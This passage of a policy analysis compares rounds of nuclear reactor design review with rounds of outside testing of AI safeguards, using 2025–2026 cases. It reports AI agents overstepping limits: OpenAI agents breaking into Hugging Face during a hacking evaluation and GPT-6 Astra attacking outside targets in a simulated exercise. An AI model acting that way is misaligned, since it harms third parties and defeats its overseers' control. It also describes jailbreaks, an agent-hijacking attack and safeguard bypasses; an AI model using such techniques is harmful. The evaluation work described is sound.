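In late 2013 AREVA proposed freezing the design in the chapters with few open issues, so that the staff could finish them. The staff dropped the draft-answer procedure and began holding a weekly public conference call to clarify their questions. The new plan made the work easier to manage, and by late 2014 the staff had completed some of these chapters on schedule. AREVA then pointed out that it had revised its chapters after the staff reviewed them, so parts of the staff's work were out of date. The staff checked that the revisions did not contradict their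 findings. In February 2015 AREVA asked them to suspend the review.

If the applicant keeps changing finished parts of the design, the number of rounds has no obvious limit. A longer schedule would not have solved this problem and might have given AREVA more time to make changes.

### When parallel tests can replace rounds

Testers can avoid some rounds by running several tests at once instead of waiting for each result. AI developers often protect a model with a classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. Suppose a classifier has a million possible settings, from lenient to strict, and a tester wants the most lenient one that blocks a known attack. If one setting blocks the attack, all stricter ones do too.

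A tester who has a million settings to search and tries one per round should start in the middle. Each test can rule out half of the remaining settings, so only one is left after 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

If the tester instead tries k settings in each round, spaced evenly, they divide the remaining settings into k + 1 groups. The results show which group contains the answer. To find it among n settings in r rounds, the tester therefore needs

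(k + 1)ʳ ≥ n.

For a million settings, the choices include:

| Rounds | Tests in each round | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 6 | 9 | 54 |
| 3 | 99 | 297 |
| 2 | 999 | 1,998 |
| 1 | 999,999 | 999,999 |

Cutting the search from 20 rounds to two takes about 100 times as many tests but saves 18 weeks if each round lasts a week. This is worthwhile for an AI evaluator who can run thousands of tests overnight, but probably not for an engineer who needs a test rig and a valve for every test. Cutting from two rounds to one saves only one more week and takes 500 times as many tests as two rounds, so even an AI evaluator would usually accept a second round.

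The method works only if the tester can write down all the tests in a round before seeing any of the results. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a case in which this was impossible. In July 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it found it could get past those protections by combining the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

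CAISI could not have run the combined attack at the same time as its search for the flaws, because the attack used what the search had found. A tester with enough computing power could in theory try every possible sequence of steps at once, but an attack with five steps and 100 options at each has 100⁵, or 10 billion, sequences. Testing one step at a time takes at most 500 tests, in five rounds, if the tester can see which option works at each step. Real attacks are even harder to test in parallel, because nobody has a complete list of the options.

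Developers can make the same trade-off when they fix a flaw. A developer can prepare ten possible fixes and ask the testers to try them all, instead of submitting one at a time. That could replace several rounds with one. The developer still has to learn about the flaw before preparing the fixes, and the testers still can't retest until they have them.

### Complete and incomplete rounds in AI

In four published cases from 2025 and 2026, outside testers found a weakness in an AI product and the developer responded with a fix, but outsiders did not always get to check the result:

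| Safeguards tested | Weakness found | Fix | Outside retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent's security | By CAISI, in work OpenAI dates to July 2025 | Within one business day | None reported |
| OpenAI's protections against biological misuse | By AISI, from May 2025 | Repeatedly, until August 2025 | Repeatedly, until August 2025 |
| GPT-5.5's protections against hacking | By AISI, before the April 2026 release | Several updates, undated | AISI could not check the final version |
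| Claude Fable 5's protections against hacking | By Amazon researchers, by 12 June 2026 | New classifier, by 30 June | By CAISI, by 30 June |

AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 comes closest to the repeated rounds of a reactor review. AISI attacked prototypes of the safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met about weekly, and AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses.

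OpenAI made these rounds faster by giving AISI access that a real attacker would lack. AISI could use versions of the models without some of their guardrails and read the reasoning of the AI system that monitored for misuse. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, so AISI did not have to keep evading it.

AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Near the end, it could still find universal jailbreaks, but they required sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings during development. This is good evidence about the fixes because AISI looked for new attacks instead of only repeating the old ones. The US standards agency NIST, which houses CAISI, also credits the two institutes' work with concrete security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic.

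OpenAI doesn't say how many rounds there were or how long each fix took. There was time for 10 to 14 weekly meetings between May and GPT-5's release on 7 August, depending on when in May the work began. Some fixes may have taken several weeks, and the teams may have dealt with several others at a single meeting.

The dates are clearer for Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives its account of what followed. Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using the models. It could not check users' nationality quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone.

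Anthropic then trained a new classifier to block the technique, and CAISI tested the safeguards with and without the classifier. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The fix, the retest and the government's decision together took 18 days.

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and that CAISI considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, the case is better evidence of how fast a developer can complete a round than of how much safer the round made the model. Anthropic also argues that the weakness was minor, because less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. It had a commercial interest in saying so while the controls were in force, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check the claim.

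### Quick fixes and retraining

How long a fix takes depends on what the developer has to change. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws within one business day. It dealt with some of AISI's reports by changing the product's software or how it enforced its policies, and with others by training its classifiers further.

Anthropic's new classifier took at most 18 days, but it added to existing safeguards. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic wrote that it had been improving those safeguards for "the past few months". In the last month it also moved staff from other teams, doubling the number of researchers and engineers on the work. The extra people may well have helped, since several teams can build separate safeguards at the same time.

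Retraining the model can take longer. According to METR's August 2026 investigation, OpenAI agents in a July hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI afterwards trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably and to respect safety restrictions, and it added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity. The company began releasing Astra on 3 September, according to OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026). The release began at most about nine weeks after the break-in, though OpenAI had probably started some of the training earlier.

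After this fix, Astra still attacked outside targets in AISI's simulated hacking exercise. AISI had built a new test instead of replaying the Hugging Face incident, and a replay might not have revealed this behavior.

The kind of fix also determines how much testers need to repeat. A software patch may affect only one part of a product. A new classifier works outside the model, so earlier measurements of what the model can do should still be valid. But testers need to look for ways around the classifier and for harmless requests that it blocks. Retraining can change the model's behaviour anywhere, so in principle it puts every earlier result in doubt. An evaluator can rerun automated tests overnight, but experts need time to attack the retrained model again.

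Side effects of a fix can lead to further rounds. Fable 5's new classifier blocked more harmless coding requests than before, and Anthropic said it would keep adjusting it. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that a change to a different set of safeguards had reduced by about 85% the number of biology questions that the system passed to a less capable model. Most of those questions were presumably harmless, but when a developer loosens a safeguard that much, someone should check whether it now also lets dangerous requests through.

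### Testing the version that people use

A review can include several rounds and still leave out the last retest. AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that defeated its safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI to check was set up incorrectly, so AISI could not confirm that the final safeguards worked.

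OpenAI also had evidence from outside red-teamers who had attacked the safeguards. The final version blocked every serious jailbreak that they had found and OpenAI had verified, but blocking known attacks is an easier test than resisting new ones. AISI had found its jailbreak in less than a working day, so the obvious retest would have been to give its experts at least another day with the corrected version. But the experts had no working copy of it, and a longer evaluation window would have helped only if OpenAI had used the time to provide one.

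SecureBio tested two GPT-5.5 checkpoints that differed slightly from the model OpenAI released, and planned to repeat its evaluations on the released model and report any differences as needed. This approach is reasonable when the changes are small and the developer can still fix any problems the tests find. It is riskier when the developer can't undo the harm after release, such as when a model helps someone make a biological weapon.

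Aircraft regulators try to prevent such mismatches by checking that the article being tested matches the drawings. An AI developer could similarly give evaluators a digital fingerprint of the model's files and safeguard settings, then confirm that the released version has the same one. If the fingerprints differed, the evaluators would know to repeat some tests, but they would still have to judge which ones, as NRC staff did when AREVA revised chapters the staff had already reviewed.

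### Whether a mature safety case needs fewer rounds

One objection is that the delays come from slow applicants and unfinished designs. If so, an applicant with a complete design and good evidence would need few rounds, and we could learn little from the NRC's experience about how long a review has to take.

Much of the record supports the objection. NuScale and AREVA kept changing their designs during the review, whereas the AP1000's certification took about half as long as the AP600's because the earlier review had settled many of the questions. NRC staff also believe that starting with a mature design and a complete application is the best way to reduce the demands on an applicant early in a review.

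Better communication can shorten the rounds that remain. Shams and Smith (2022), in *Response to the NuScale Design Certification Application Lessons Learned Report*, write that NRC staff and Kairos settled more than 400 questions about the Hermes reactor through audits and requests to confirm specific facts, which reduced the need for formal RAIs. The Nuclear Energy Institute attributes faster progress in audits to more frequent contact, including in-person meetings. A reviewer who misunderstands an answer can find out in the same meeting instead of months later.

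But some of the rounds had only moved to before the official review began. NRC staff audited a draft of Kairos's application, and the company revised it in response. After the NRC refused the APR1400 application, the applicants spent a year improving it. These exchanges also consisted of questions, changes and another check. A company can do some of this work by itself, for example by testing a valve before it applies, but the testing and redesign still take time that isn't counted in the length of the review.

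A mature design can also contain faults that only a new reviewer will notice. OpenAI had developed its hacking safeguards over three earlier models, but AISI still defeated the GPT-5.5 version in six hours. If reviewers find a serious fault, the developer has to fix it and someone has to check the fix. A review can therefore finish in one round only if the reviewers find nothing that needs changing, which nobody can know in advance.

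Developers can leave outside evaluators fewer weaknesses to find by doing more rounds of testing and fixes themselves first. OpenAI describes Astra as significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training methods along with internal and external testing and fixes. If a developer did these early rounds well, outside evaluators would need the evaluation window mainly to check the finished version, though AISI's tests of Astra show that they should still expect to find some weaknesses.

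### A number of rounds, each with its own length

The objection is right that no fixed period follows from the NRC's records. The minimum is the number of rounds in the longest chain multiplied by the time each takes or, if the rounds differ in length, the sum of their lengths. Four rounds could take anywhere from less than two weeks to about a year:

| Kind of round | Days per round | Days for four rounds |
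|---|---|---|
| Reactor question, with 60 days to answer and 30 to assess | 90 | 360 |
| New AI classifier, at the pace of Fable 5 | 18 | 72 |
| Weekly exchange between testers and developer | 7 | 28 |
| One-day software patch and two days of retesting | 3 | 12 |

The 18 days come from a single case. Anthropic had strong reason to hurry because two of its newest models were offline, so a developer under less pressure might take longer. However, the 18 days also include the time the government took to decide. The two days for retesting a patch are an assumption, since OpenAI reports no retest of the ChatGPT Agent fix.

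Twenty business days, or 28 calendar days, is enough for four weekly rounds, or for building one new classifier with ten days left to find the weakness it addresses. It isn't enough to build a second classifier at the same pace, and it would probably be too short for a developer to retrain a model and have outsiders thoroughly test it again. An evaluator with unlimited computing power could run the tests faster but would still have to wait for the developer's fixes.

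A deadline can also give the developer a reason to delay. If the release date can't move and the developer delivers its fix the day before, the evaluators have almost no time to check it, however long the review period was. A regulator could avoid this by requiring a retest of the version meant for release and postponing the release if the developer is late.

Such a rule would need a stopping point, because testers may always find another weakness. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any AI model completely resistant to jailbreaks. The regulator could, for instance, end the rounds when a skilled team has spent 100 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. Ten people could do that in less than two working days. GPT-5.5 would have failed on the first day of testing, and the length of the review would then have depended on how quickly OpenAI fixed it.
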